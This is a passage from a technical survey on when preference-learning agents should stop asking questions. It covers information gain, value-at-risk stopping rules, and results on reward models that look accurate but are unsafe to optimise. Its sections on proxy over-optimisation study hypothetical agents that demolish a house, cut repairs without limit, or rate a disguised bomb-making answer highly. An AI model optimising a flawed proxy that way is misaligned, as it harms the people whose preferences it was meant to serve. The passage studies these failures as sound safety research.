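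Information gain favours questions that people can answer. It equals the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate would gain little by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, because the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart and would almost be guessing.

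The proof of the theorem relies on diminishing returns. A list of questions gives at most the sum of the information each would give if the robot asked it alone. If even the best question gives less information than it costs, so does any list of questions. This seems to rule out cases like the three-plan example, where one question was worth nothing but two were worth asking.

However, the proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance, and an agent that decides after each answer whether to continue can sometimes do better. Suppose that each question in the three-plan example costs 0.25 bits. The first question gains 0.21 bits, so according to the theorem the agent should not ask it. But the agent could ask it and then ask once more only if the answer is unfavourable. That happens 18% of the time, and the second question then gains 0.53 bits. On average this strategy gains 0.307 bits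 and costs 0.295, so it is 0.012 bits better than stopping at once.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that information gain lacks the stronger kind of diminishing returns, which would cover questions chosen based on earlier answers. They say this about how the robot picks its questions, and repeat the stopping theorem with the same proof.

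The rule worked about as intended in simulations of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. The cost function favoured questions in which the two movements differed mainly in one respect. The researchers tuned a constant in this function on 100 simulated users so that the robot would stop roughly when its estimate of their preferences levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the robot stopped when its total information gain minus total cost was close to the maximum.

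Tuning the constant required the users' true preferences, which a robot working with real people would not have. The researchers also measured success in information, so the results don't show how much better the robot's behaviour would have been with more questions. Real people took part in a separate comparison of question types, but each answered a fixed number of questions.

### Adaptive stopping with language models

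Researchers now use information gain to fit language models to individual users. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises a person's values as 32 numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty, and uses them to steer a language model's answers. The system picks the survey question that should reveal most about how the person would answer a set of other questions. It therefore gives no weight to learning details of the profile that don't affect those answers, which deals with part of the problem that Wilde and colleagues describe.

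VISTA stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal. It uses this threshold instead of an explicit cost for each question. The researchers set the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

They tested VISTA on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about subjects such as religion, politics and science. They measured how much a person's answers improved the model's predictions of that person's other answers. VISTA asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions before stopping, and achieved 93.5% of the improvement that a full set of answers would have given.

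Most of this saving came from choosing good questions. The first question gave 43.5% of the improvement, and the first two together gave 70.1%. The experiment allowed at most ten questions, so the stopping test saved only about two. Asking all ten would have raised accuracy by another 0.32 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

For comparison, the researchers ran a standard adaptive questionnaire, which places each person on a single scale and stops once it has measured that position precisely enough. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the improvement. On a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, it almost never reached the required precision, and used nearly all of its ten questions to get 58.3% of the improvement. VISTA got 62.5% on the same survey after about a quarter of the 33 available questions, though the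 difference between the two percentages was within the margin of error. With simulated food preferences, the standard method stopped after 10 of 20 comparisons and VISTA after 14.7, and both kept more than 90% of what they would have gained from all 20.

On the second survey, VISTA stopped with more than a third of the available improvement still missing, which shows a weakness of stopping when questions become uninformative. A low information gain can mean that the agent's profile of the person is already accurate, or only that the remaining questions would add little to it. The threshold also doesn't depend on how the model will use the profile. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers are only modestly related to behaviour, and leave open whether the profile would steer a model well in concrete dilemmas.

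### Setting the price of a question

To compare the value of information with its cost, an agent needs both in the same units. The costs Boutilier lists include mental effort, time and computing, and Bıyık and colleagues add the number of similar questions the person has already seen. It is hard to say how much of any of these a given improvement in a plan is worth. Baarslag and Kaisers leave measuring "user bother" in negotiations to later work.

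The cost assigned to a question can matter a great deal. In the three-plan example, a cost of 1 is a lot for one question, since it is a tenth of what the sale is worth to an owner who wants it. At a cost of 0.5, the agent would ask again after a favourable answer, because the second question is worth 0.66. If the second answer is also favourable, the chance that selling the house is a disaster falls from 1.2% to 0.14%. X would then remain the best plan whatever the third answer was, so an agent looking one question ahead would stop.

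Under this rule, an agent will accept a small chance of a terrible outcome whenever reducing that chance would cost more than the expected benefit. The rule sets no separate limit on such risks, unlike rules that cap the probability of high regret. Accepting that chance is reasonable if the agent's utilities and probabilities are right, but if they understate the danger, the agent will also undervalue further questions.

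Suppose selling the house against the owner's wishes is really worth −1,000, but the agent has recorded it as −90. After one favourable answer, the agent values X at 8.78, although its true expected value is −2.3. It also values a second question at 0.66, although the question is worth 2.33. If the question costs 1, the agent sells the house when it should have asked again.

An agent that overestimates how reliable the answers are can do similar damage. If the owner answers correctly only 70% of the time but the agent assumes 90%, the chance of disaster after one favourable answer is 4.5%, not the 1.2% the agent calculates. The cautious plan would then be the better choice.

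The agent can also understate a danger without making any mistake about what the person prefers. Dividing every number in a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents. If only hypothesis 2 is rescaled this way, the three plans are worth 0.6, −9 and 1 when that hypothesis is true. Before any questions, plan X then has an expected value of 8.1 and the cautious plan 5.46, while the first question is worth about 0.5. If that question costs 1, the agent would sell the house without asking anything, with a 10% chance that the owner wanted to keep it.

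Boutilier acknowledges that averaging over utility functions makes sense only if they share a common scale, and suggests that readers who doubt that they do think of the utilities as amounts of money. This is easier to do for rental cars than for a house that the owner may want to keep in the family.

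## Stopping when low regret is probable enough

The owner of the house could tell the agent to keep learning until it is 95% sure that its plan is nearly as good as the best one available. This limits the chance of a serious mistake directly, without setting a penalty for each question.

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Trinh, Chen and Brown built a rule of this kind for robots that learn by watching people. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), Brown and Niekum had imagined a hospital robot that learns from an expert how to lift patients out of bed. The robot would keep requesting demonstrations until it was confident that its own way of lifting fell short of the best way by no more than an allowed margin. They called this condition demonstration sufficiency.

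### From demonstrations to a bound on regret

A demonstration is a record of what a person did in one or more situations. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such records to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation. The utility of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect over time. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a posterior over reward functions instead of a single best guess, and updates it with the Boltzmann model of choice.

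Trinh and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of weights on known features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has hit something. There are infinitely many such lists, so the robot can't go through them one by one as in the three-plan example. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves step by step through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. After every new demonstration, the robot goes through these steps:

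1. It updates the posterior and draws n reward functions from it, R₁ to Rₙ.
2. It finds the policy π that is best under the single most probable reward function.
3. For each sample Rᵢ, it calculates the normalised regret of π, [V*(Rᵢ) − V(π, Rᵢ)] / [V*(Rᵢ) − V(random, Rᵢ)]. Here V(π, Rᵢ) is the utility of π if Rᵢ is the true reward function, V* is the utility of the best policy, and "random" is a policy that picks every action by chance.
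4. It sorts the n regrets from smallest to largest and uses one near the top as an upper bound on the value-at-risk.
5. If this bound is no more than a tolerance ε, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest number z for which P(regret ≤ z) is at least α. For example, a value-at-risk of 0.1 at the 95% level means that, under the posterior, the regret has at least a 95% chance of being 0.1 or less.

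A normalised regret of 0 means that the policy is as good as possible, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. Normalising also removes the problem of rescaled utilities, because dividing all the utilities under one hypothesis by ten leaves every normalised regret unchanged. But a low normalised regret can be misleading when random behaviour is disastrous. A car that closes 90% of the gap between random steering and perfect driving may still drive terribly.

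### Allowing for a limited number of samples

The robot needs an estimate of the value-at-risk that is probably above the true value. With 100 samples and a level of 95%, the obvious estimate, the 95th smallest regret, would be too low more than half the time because the samples are random. The robot therefore has to use a larger sampled regret.

The correction comes from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Each sample has a probability α of falling below the true value-at-risk, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The jth smallest sample, Zⱼ, is above the value-at-risk if at most j − 1 samples fall below it, so

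P(VaR < Zⱼ) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to j − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. For 100 samples and a level of 95%, this probability is 88% for the 98th smallest sample and 96% for the 99th. The 99th is therefore the first that gives a bound with at least 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples, the robot can use about the 961st, which is much closer to the 950th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret isn't a 95%-confidence bound.

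The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of a Markov chain tend to be similar. Brown and Niekum reduced this problem by keeping only every twentieth step. The 95% confidence also applies to a single test, but the robot repeats the test after each demonstration and stops the first time it passes. If the true value-at-risk stayed just above the tolerance through 20 tests, and each had an independent 5% chance of error, the robot would stop too early 64% of the time. Drawing more samples narrows the range of true values for which this can happen, but it can't correct a wrong posterior.

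### Tests in simulation and with people

Trinh and colleagues tried the rule on four simulated robot tasks. Two of them, crossing a grid with different kinds of terrain and driving in traffic, had a limited number of possible situations. The other two, landing a spacecraft and guiding an arm around a pit of lava, allowed continuous movement. They set the level at 95% and used tolerances from 0.1 to 0.5.

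They compared it with two simpler rules adapted from other kinds of machine learning. A robot using the convergence rule stops when its policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. A robot using the validation rule sets aside some demonstrations, say every fifth, and stops when its policy chooses the same action as the person in all of them.

The researchers scored each rule by its F1 score, which is 1 when the robot always stops at the right time and falls when it stops too soon or continues after its policy is good enough. On the grid and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 at every tolerance and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the value-at-risk rule but scored much lower, since a policy can stay the same just because the latest demonstrations repeat earlier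 ones. On the two continuous tasks, the value-at-risk rule needed the fewest demonstrations. Across the tests, its F1 scores were significantly better than the convergence rule's but not significantly better than the validation rule's, so its advantage over the validation rule was that it took less of the person's time.

Most of these simulated teachers acted perfectly. In a smaller experiment with flawed demonstrations, the robot's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. It wrongly declared that it had seen enough less than 5% of the time until about 20% of them were suboptimal. The amount of noise the rule can tolerate depends on β, the robot's estimate of the teacher's reliability. When Brown and Niekum simulated a teacher who acted at random a fifth of the time, the bounds were accurate with β between 1 and 10. With β set to 50, which treats the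 teacher as almost perfect, the bounds often fell below the true regret.

Eleven people then taught the robot on the grid and driving tasks, without knowing which rule it was using.

| Task and rule | Share of situations demonstrated | Rating of the final policy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, value-at-risk | 22% | 4.31 |
| Grid, convergence | 45% | 3.47 |
| Grid, validation | 64% | 4.00 |
| Driving, value-at-risk | 25% | 4.15 |
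| Driving, convergence | 69% | 3.00 |
| Driving, validation | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, perhaps because people picked informative situations while the simulated teachers picked at random. On average, 14% of the participants' demonstrations on the grid and 8% in driving were suboptimal.

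Participants in the study either followed a reward function that the researchers gave them or wrote their own as weights on the robot's features. The robot could therefore always represent what they wanted, which made this part of the problem easier than it would be in practice.

### Why earlier bounds needed so many demonstrations

Long before this, researchers had worked out how many demonstrations would guarantee low regret, but the numbers were impractical. Trinh and colleagues calculated that a bound published by Abbeel and Ng in 2004 requires 64,963 demonstrations for a normalised regret of 0.5. For a regret of 0.1, a bound by Syed and Schapire requires 3,654,126.

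Both bounds limit how far the demonstrator's average behaviour in a sample can differ from their long-run average. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many. Brown and Niekum found that their method could give a bound from one demonstration that Syed and Schapire's formula would need 23,146 to match.

The older bounds, however, guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's without needing a prior over reward functions or a model of human error. The Bayesian method needs both, and calculates its 95% probability from them.

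These assumptions let the robot ignore reward functions that the person's behaviour makes very unlikely. Brown and Niekum showed why this matters in a driving simulation, where they ranked three policies using one demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided other cars but preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. A worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last, because its choice of lanes differed most from the demonstrator's. The value-at-risk bound ranked all three correctly.

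### Choosing demonstrations that bring the end nearer

A robot can stop learning sooner if it chooses which situations the person demonstrates. Trinh and colleagues had the robot ask about the starting point where the value-at-risk of its regret was highest, which reduced the number of situations needed by about 13%. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in this method. High regret from one starting point may come from a mistake the robot would make several moves later, and a demonstration from that later point would be more useful.

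Their alternative measures information gain about the robot's own mistakes rather than about the person's preferences in general. In each situation, the robot considers whether its planned action is at least as good as each alternative, slightly worse, or worse by more than an allowed amount. It then requests the demonstration that should tell it most about which of these is true. It therefore doesn't need to learn the exact reward of a situation it already knows to avoid.

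Bajgar and colleagues aim for essentially the same condition as Trinh and colleagues, a probability of at least 1 − δ that regret is no more than ε. They proved that a robot using their method is expected to meet it after a finite number of demonstrations, even if the expert makes mistakes. Until a policy meets the condition, there is some situation in which the robot has a real chance of making a costly mistake. Watching the expert in that situation gives the robot at least a minimum amount of information. The robot starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep gaining that much information forever.

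The proof's limit on the number of demonstrations is too loose to predict how long the process will take. For 100 situations, four actions, ε and δ of 0.1, a β of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, its formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In experiments on a 10-by-10 grid with two starting points, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited situations met the condition with ε and δ of 0.1 within 50 demonstrations. Requesting demonstrations where the value-at-risk was highest did worse on that grid, but about equally well on a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere.

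All of these tests need a posterior, which is slow to calculate because a Markov chain typically has to solve the planning problem again for each new set of weights it considers. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) replaces the chain with a neural network that learns an approximate posterior directly. The method can handle the spacecraft task and two Atari games, and is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. The paper uses it to choose demonstrations and find cautious policies, but not to decide when to stop. A stopping test based on this method would have to allow for errors in the approximation, which the order-statistic correction doesn't cover.

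### A disaster just outside the limit

In the three-plan example, plan X has a regret of 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. At the 90% level, its value-at-risk is 0, so the agent would stop and sell the house at any tolerance, even though the cautious plan has a higher expected value. At the 95% level, its value-at-risk is 100, so the agent has to keep learning.

The agent doesn't consider the cautious plan because, like the robot in Trinh and colleagues' experiments, it tests only the policy that is best under the most probable reward function. The cautious plan isn't the best under either hypothesis, so the agent never tests it. Trinh and colleagues note that a robot can apply the test to any policy. With a tolerance of 5, the cautious plan would pass at once because its regret is 4.

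At the 95% level, the agent would keep asking until one hypothesis reached a probability of 98.8%. This happens to be the best stopping point when each question subtracts 1 from the payoff, but the agent would stop there even if selling against the owner's wishes were worth −9,000 instead of −90. Plan X would then have an expected value of about −100, but its value-at-risk would still be 0. Raising the level to 99% would make the agent keep asking until the probability reached 99.86%, and X's expected value would still be negative, at −2.3.

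Value-at-risk puts a limit on how often regret may exceed the tolerance but ignores by how much. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make this criticism and recommend conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes. For regret, at level α, it is

CVaR = min over σ of { σ + E[max(0, regret − σ)] / (1 − α) }

At the 95% level, this is the average regret in the worst 5% of cases. The table compares the two measures for plan X.

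| Probability of hypothesis 1 | VaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% if −90 becomes −9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 9,010 |
| 98.8% | 0 | 24 | 2,198 |
| 99.86% | 0 | 2.7 | 247 |

At the 90% level, value-at-risk accepted X immediately, but the conditional value-at-risk is 100. With a tolerance of 5, an agent using conditional value-at-risk to test X would need two favourable answers in a row before selling, or four if the stakes were higher.

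Estimating this measure requires samples from the part of the posterior where the disasters are. When hypothesis 2 has a probability of 1.2%, an agent that draws 100 samples has a 29% chance of never drawing it, in which case it would estimate the conditional value-at-risk of X as 0. The order-statistic correction doesn't directly help, because it accounts for how many samples lie above a point but not for how bad they are.

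An agent that considers only the worst cases can also be too cautious. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never joins a busy motorway. They therefore have the agent maximise λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where λ is between 0 and 1 and CVaR is now the average value in the worst cases. When hypothesis 1 has a probability of 98.8%, plan X has an expected value of 8.78 and a CVaR of −14.4 at the 95% level. The agent would choose X over the cautious plan only if λ were above 0.88.

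They tested this on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of becoming very expensive as the machine ages. An agent that considered only the average never replaced any parts. One that considered only the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate settings gave up a little expected value for much better results in the worst cases.

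Developers also apply conditional value-at-risk to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model to improve the average score of its worst responses. The bad cases there are responses that one reward model scores low, whereas the agent choosing whether to sell the house has to account for the possibility that its reward function might be wrong.

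### Comparing the plan with a safe alternative

Sometimes a person already has a policy that is safe but mediocre, such as the one a robot came with. For these cases, Trinh and colleagues offer a second stopping rule. The robot calculates its improvement over the baseline,

improvement = [V(π, R) − V(baseline, R)] / V(baseline, R)

for each sampled reward function, and stops when a lower bound on this improvement exceeds a target. On the four simulated tasks, the F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1 for targets of 20%, 40% and 60%. They fell slightly on the grid and driving tasks as the target rose, because the robot more often kept asking when its policy was already good enough. The formula needs a baseline with positive utility, since dividing by a negative number would make an improvement look like a loss.

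If renting out the house is the baseline, plan X is a 67% improvement under hypothesis 1 and a 1,600% loss under hypothesis 2. At the 90% level, the lower bound is still 67%, so the agent would again sell the house. Adding a baseline doesn't change the decision as long as the agent ignores how large the losses are in the remaining 10%.

The conclusion changes if the agent averages those losses. Compared with renting, X gains 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 96 with probability 0.1, an average loss of 6. In the worst 10% of cases, the average loss is 96. Brown and colleagues use this kind of comparison in a version of their method that uses the demonstrator's behaviour as the baseline. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that such an agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure what is good, and behaves differently where the posterior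 puts a high probability on something else being better.

A baseline also gives the agent something to do when its new plan fails the test. It can keep renting out the house while it learns more about what the owner wants.

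## Why an accurate model of preferences may still be unsafe to optimise

An agent could also use a validation rule like the one Trinh and colleagues tested, and stop asking questions once its model predicts held-back answers accurately enough. Developers judge many machine-learning systems this way, and it works well if the system later faces the same mix of cases. But an agent that searches for the best plan changes that mix, because it picks whatever its model rates highest.

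### A rare action that the model overrates

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has a low average error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. For example, an agent that has learned how to look after a house from records of past decisions might have a model that is exactly right about two common actions but badly wrong about a rare one.

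| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Repaint the walls | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Demolish the house | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011, about 0.1% of the range of true rewards. But the agent demolishes the house, because that action has the highest learned reward. Its regret is 1 on the scale that Fluri and colleagues use, where the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Testing the model on another 1,000 decisions of the same kind might not reveal the problem, since there is a 37% chance that none of them is a demolition.

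A low enough error does rule this out. Fluri and colleagues prove that if every action has some chance of appearing in the data, there is an error limit ε that keeps regret below any chosen level L. For a single decision, their formula guarantees this when

ε < d × L / √2

where d is the share of the rarest action and ε is a fraction of the range of true rewards. To keep regret below 0.5 in the example, the average error would have to be under 0.00035. If demolitions made up one in a million decisions, it would have to be under 0.00000035. The formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so better mathematics would not relax the requirement much.

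A developer is more likely to fix the error limit first and then collect data. For any fixed limit ε, some data distributions are unsafe, meaning that a reward model can meet the limit and still lead to high regret. This is possible whenever the actions of some bad policy make up less than ε of the data. With a limit of 1%, a hundred bad policies with no actions in common are enough to make every distribution unsafe, because the actions of at least one must make up 1% of the data or less.

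In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many languages and styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any of the training data will look like that, so a reward model could rate such an answer highly with almost no effect on its average error.

These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. How reassuring this is depends on which actions the agent considers. An agent that chose only between repairing and repainting would never encounter the error about demolition, but one that compared every possible action would be sure to find it. Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test of whether a data distribution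 is safe to optimise on. It requires the true reward function, so an agent still learning preferences can't use it to decide when to stop.

### What a penalty for unusual behaviour repairs

Developers often train a policy with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a technique called regularisation. When they train language models on human comparisons, the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

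(probability under the reference policy) × exp(learned reward / λ)

If the reference policy for the house takes each action as often as it appears in the data, and λ is 1, the probability of demolition rises only from 0.1% to 0.14%, so the penalty almost entirely corrects the mistake.

The penalty fails if the model overrates demolition by more. With a learned reward of 10 instead of 1.1, the agent would demolish the house 91% of the time, although the model's average error would still be only 1%. If demolition were a thousand times rarer, a learned reward of about 17 would produce the same 91% rate, with an average error of less than 0.002%. As an action becomes rarer, the overestimate needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the action's weight in the average error falls in proportion to its frequency.

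Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for language models. No matter how the developer chooses the prompts, the training data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real models to meet this condition, since a language model gives almost all possible answers a tiny probability. They also prove that regularised training produces a policy with lower regret than the reference policy if the error is low enough and the reference policy leaves room for improvement. As before, the error may have to be impractically low.

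### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also omit something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that all matter to the person. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

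For example, let a be the rental income from the house and b its state of repair, with a + b ≤ 0. The owner's true utility is −(e^(−a) + e^(−b)), so a change in either attribute matters more when that attribute is low. The agent's proxy counts only income.

| Income, a | State of repair, b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148 |

If the house starts in good repair but earns little income, the agent first makes the owner better off. An owner who checked the results then might well decide that the proxy was good enough. But the agent keeps optimising the proxy, and the owner's loss eventually grows without limit.

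Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens whenever an incomplete proxy is fully optimised, by any method, under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or has utility below any given level. Diminishing returns can meet this condition, because each further gain in income is worth less to the owner while the repairs it displaces are worth more. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the example, if the state of repair could not fall below −1, utility could never drop below about −3.1.

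In one example, a recommender system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of the four attributes.

One remedy is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Such an agent is hard to build because it would have to protect things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the house example, the owner would tell the agent to raise income while income matters more than repairs, then switch it to repairs or turn it off once the two matter equally.

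This remedy also has conditions. If an agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before the person can react, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from one attribute goes into the proxy. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most, and the agent must change the world only slightly between updates. If the proxy can hold k attributes, each step then makes the person better off until the k + 1 most important attributes matter equally. An agent that also leaves omitted attributes alone will eventually reach the best possible state, provided each new proxy contains both the attribute that matters most and the one that matters least.

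The person in this model only has to judge what matters most in the present state, and keep doing so as the state changes. They never have to describe all of their preferences.

### How much information a safe objective would need

A developer might hope to avoid these updates by collecting enough information about people's preferences at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information this would take. The paper studies objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about, and assumes that the developer sets the objective once.

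Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences, such as an untrained neural network controlling a robot. The robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want, and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is performance below a threshold V set between these baselines, so a catastrophic agent does worse than one that knows nothing.

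For the agent to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward function:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/w) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − w))]

Here w is the value of maximising an unrelated reward function plus half the standard deviation of the result. The attainability p is the highest chance, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The term in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula divides by p because most outcomes on a list of safe ones will turn out to be impossible, so the list has to be long.

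With a threshold of 0.5, w of 0.01 and p of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. That would fit in a 290-megabyte file, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a person would have to answer at least 2.3 billion questions. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains software for a power company, where one outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of them.

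For the expression in square brackets to equal a terabyte at the same threshold, w would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This is conceivable if nearly every possible record of the future is worthless. But a person could rule out most worthless futures with a few examples if the agent could generalise from them. In the main theorem it can't, because the reward of each outcome is assumed to be independent of all the others. An agent that learns that one ruined power grid is bad therefore learns nothing about the next.

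A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that p might stay just as small, because similar outcomes may tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument is less convincing for broad clusters. If all outcomes in which the grid runs as it does today formed one cluster, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

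The proof also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve, and that the agent fully knows its environment. A less capable agent may be safer. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can produce more value than the know-nothing policy if the agent optimises it gently enough. They model gentle optimisation with the same kind of KL penalty, and mention stopping the search early as another way to limit an agent.

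This is compatible with the negative results of Fluri and colleagues, who ask whether every accurate reward model is safe under a given penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove only that some proxy and some strength of optimisation do better than nothing. They do not say how to find that strength or how large the gain would be. Their theorems also don't cover an agent that keeps learning preferences while it acts, which they name as a promising way out.

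### Behaviour that fits opposite preferences

More data would reduce a reward model's average error, but some questions about a person's preferences would stay open even if the agent could predict everything that person does. Researchers call such preferences unidentifiable.

A mild form arises in any task with several steps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour fits a whole family of reward functions:

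r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of Φ in the next situation) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ gives each situation any number at all. The agent loses on leaving a situation whatever bonus it expected on entering, so the best policy stays the same. The choice of Φ is harmless until the environment changes. If an action starts to lead to a different situation, the bonuses no longer cancel out, and two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can lead to different plans. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is also impossible to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs and patience using behaviour alone. But some predictions about new circumstances are the same whichever explanation is true.

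*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, but whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. In general, that person's behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. An agent that learned only this would have no basis for choosing another action if the preferred one became unavailable.

The ambiguity is far worse if the agent doesn't know how well people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which includes the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume that the agent already predicts behaviour perfectly, so a stopping rule based on accuracy would end learning. Yet every reward function fits the behaviour if the agent pairs it with a suitable planner.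 For example, someone who sells a house may want to sell it and be acting sensibly, or may want to keep it and be choosing the worst option every time.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for inferring preferences. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, for example that the person wants nothing, or that whatever they do is what they want. A realistic account has to specify hundreds of biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, assuming simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic account is more complex.

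In the three-plan example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the owner's answers are right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. Any series of answers is then equally probable under hypotheses 1 and 2, so the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 would still be 90% after a thousand questions.

### A wrong model of how people choose

Most systems avoid this paralysis by assuming that people are roughly rational, usually with the Boltzmann model. As the Linda problem showed, the agent can then become confident in a false conclusion.

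Suppose the owner wants to keep the house, but the agent's questions draw attention to the money, so the owner favours selling in 80% of the answers. The agent assumes that answers are right 90% of the time. After 20 questions, it will typically have heard 16 answers for selling and 4 against, which raises the odds on hypothesis 1 from 9:1 to about 2.5 trillion:1. The value of another question and the value-at-risk are then both practically zero, so the agent would stop under either rule and sell.

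The agent could check whether the answers fit its model. Four or more mistakes in 20 answers would not be surprising, since a person who is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of making that many. But the chance of 20 or more mistakes in 100 answers is only 0.2%, so that result would give the agent good reason to doubt its model. If the wording led the owner to favour selling exactly 90% of the time, however, the answers would fit the model and no such check could detect the wording's effect.

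In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had an agent infer the reward function from their behaviour. They knew the true reward function, so they could measure how wrong the agent's estimate was. When the agent treated a systematically biased person as someone who merely made random errors, its estimate could end up worse than before it saw any behaviour.

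The more pessimistic of the two results in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, a case Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider unlikely in practice.

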